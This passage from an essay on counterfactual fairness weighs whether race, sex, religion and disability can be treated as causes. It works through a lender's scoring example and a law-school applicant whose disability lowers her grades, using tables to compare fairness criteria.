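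VanderWeele and Robinson suggested in 2014 that a difference between races, after adjustment for early circumstances, can be read as the gap that would remain if those circumstances were equal. The lender's 1 year is then the gap in borrowing that would remain if both religions had the same mix of regions. The imagined change is to region rather than to anyone's religion, so region's link with borrowing has to be causal. If 0.5 of the 2-year difference between regions comes from parents' wealth, equalising the regions alone would leave a gap of 1.3 years. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object to this kind of counterfactual, because discrimination happens where circumstances are unequal.

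VanderWeele and Robinson also offer a stronger reading, in which race has effects through physical appearance, parents' appearance, genetic background, culture, family and neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues object that if all of these are merely signals of race, then race is little more than appearance and ancestry, a view many constructivists reject.

Silva defends treating race and sex as causes only in a footnote, where he calls the opposing argument an "old favorite zombie". In his summary, critics argue that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no obvious intervention controls them all. That conclusion doesn't follow, but Silva does not address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's different argument, about whether one aspect of a category can change without altering what the category means.

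### A choice of comparisons

Mossé and colleagues accept that race partly consists of names, schools and neighbourhoods, but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare race to colour, using the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. We can say that the bird pecks at an object because the object is crimson or because it is red. A red object cannot become blue without changing shade, but its colour can still cause the pecking. The solution is to describe colour and shade in separate models, with a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. Race and its constituents can be modelled in the same way.

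This works best when every way of changing the colour has the same effect. Turning crimson into cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does turning scarlet into turquoise. Different ways of changing race may have different effects. On a résumé, changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, could affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each change and which traits should change along with race.

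Courts face the same choice about what to hold fixed. In *Bostock* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost hers. Mossé and colleagues conclude that deciding what to hold fixed is partly a moral question.

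Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, sets out the options as a family of effects of race on a decision-maker. At one extreme, the decision-maker responds to two people who differ only in race. At the other, each person's other traits follow the distribution found within their own race. In between, some traits stay fixed and others vary with race. One randomised experiment can estimate all these effects.

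Whether a study holds other traits equal or lets them vary with the protected attribute can determine what it finds. One French study compared employers' responses to a Muslim and a Christian applicant, both of Senegalese origin, although the public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found that they showed a detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were equal.

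The lender can calculate these effects for its own scores because it knows the formulas. The table shows how much the average score changes when religion changes from 0 to 1.

| Held fixed | Score X | Score X − A | Score X − 2.2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of origin and borrowing | 0 | −1 | −2.2 |
| Place of origin only | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Neither | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Each score is free of one of these effects and has the other two. Fairness through unawareness achieves a zero in the top row. The middle row corresponds to interventional fairness and the bottom row to demographic parity, at least for averages. Someone who thinks of religion as just a label therefore has a reason to be satisfied with unawareness, while someone who thinks that a religion includes its associated places and habits has a reason to want parity. Kohler-Hausmann would say that the second person still needs a moral theory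 of which differences in treatment are wrong.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test that varies the unjust social processes behind the evidence, rather than race itself. One such process is redlining, in which lenders shut out whole neighbourhoods. A lender using the test would ask whether a short borrowing record would still predict default if banks had served every region fairly. The paper acknowledges that one cannot imagine removing redlining or segregation while leaving the rest of society as it was.

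### At birth or at application

People who agree about what an attribute is may still disagree about when the imagined change takes place. Religion shows this clearly because people can convert. The lender could consider the religion an applicant grew up in, their religion at 18, or their religion on the day they apply. Each choice sorts the same columns differently:

| Column | Religion from birth | Religion at 18 | Religion at application |
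|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | Possible cause | Possible cause | Possible cause |
| Secondary school | Possible effect | Possible cause | Possible cause |
| Years of borrowing | Possible effect | Possible effect | Possible cause |

If the change in religion happens at application, none of these columns can be an effect of religion. Any score that ignores the religion column, including X itself, is then counterfactually fair. The score X − A is unfair because editing the religion field changes it by 1. If the change happens at birth, X − A is fair and X is not. Among linear scores in A, X and Z, only those based on place of birth alone are fair in both cases.

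The date also determines what to hold fixed. A lender interested in religion from birth should not adjust for secondary school, because this would leave out any effect that passes through schooling. A lender interested in religion at 18 may have to adjust for it, because a school can influence both whether pupils convert and how they later handle money. A later date generally means more possible causes to hold fixed, which makes positivity harder to satisfy. If the database records only current religion, the lender lacks the data to study religion from birth.

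It is harder to say when a change in race or sex would occur. Mossé and colleagues mention a thought experiment in which someone alters a foetus's genes and places it with a mother of another race, but note that courts and social scientists clearly have something else in mind when they discuss the effect of race. If a law school imagines changing a woman's sex at the moment she applies, only the sex listed on her application changes, so the comparison leaves out any effect of sex on her grades. To correct for that effect, the school must imagine an earlier change, and then it has to consider whether she would still have applied.

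### The exceptional candidate

Fawkes and colleagues disagree with Silva about an applicant for whom that earlier change matters a great deal, the exceptional law school candidate whose disability halves her study time. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a score that is fair under a standard model of the applicants would treat her like an average applicant without the disability.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise her achievement. Suppose two applicants have the same grade x, only the first has the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's grade. X(1) is a person's grade with the disability, and X(0) is their grade without it.

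- The first applicant has X(1) = x, so her X(0) is at least x.
- The second applicant has X(0) = x, so their X(1) is at most x.

The first applicant's grades are both at least as high as the second's, so any score that rises with both grades, such as their average, ranks her at least as high.

A numerical example suggests that both sides are right about different things. Suppose that grades without the disability are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the disability is unrelated to ability and lowers grades by 10 points, and that only people with grades above 70 apply. Applicants without the disability then have grades from 70 to 100, averaging 85, and applicants with it have grades from 70 to 90, averaging 80. A disabled applicant with a grade of 80 would have had 90 without the disability. But a model that matches ranks among the applicants gives her 85, the average for applicants without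 the disability, as Fawkes and colleagues feared.

The table compares her with an applicant who also has a grade of 80 but no disability. Each score is the average of the applicant's grades with and without the disability.

| | True counterfactuals | Model fitted to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the applicant with the disability | 85 | 82.5 |
| Score of the applicant without it | 75 | 78.3 |
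| Difference | 10 | 4.2 |

She ranks higher either way, as Silva's argument implies, but the fitted model gives her less than half the advantage she should have. She would lose all of it if grades above 70 followed an exponential distribution, because both groups of applicants would then have the same distribution of grades. The estimated effect of the disability would be zero and the two applicants would tie, which Silva's inequality allows. Silva's defence of the definition therefore holds, but the criticism applies to models that ignore selection, and Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem.

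Silva thinks a better-motivated objection is that the applicant will still have the disability after she is admitted, and it may reduce her chance of graduating just as it reduced her grades. Similarly, a business owner who faces prejudice in the community may be more likely to default, however fair the lender's score. An admissions officer or a bank might refuse such people, believing that this protects them from failure.

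Silva answers that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain. An institution could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank everyone else by the counterfactually fair score. It could also bear more of the consequences when someone does fail. Governments or charities could cover part of a bank's losses, and a university could let struggling students transfer easily to programmes that suit them better.
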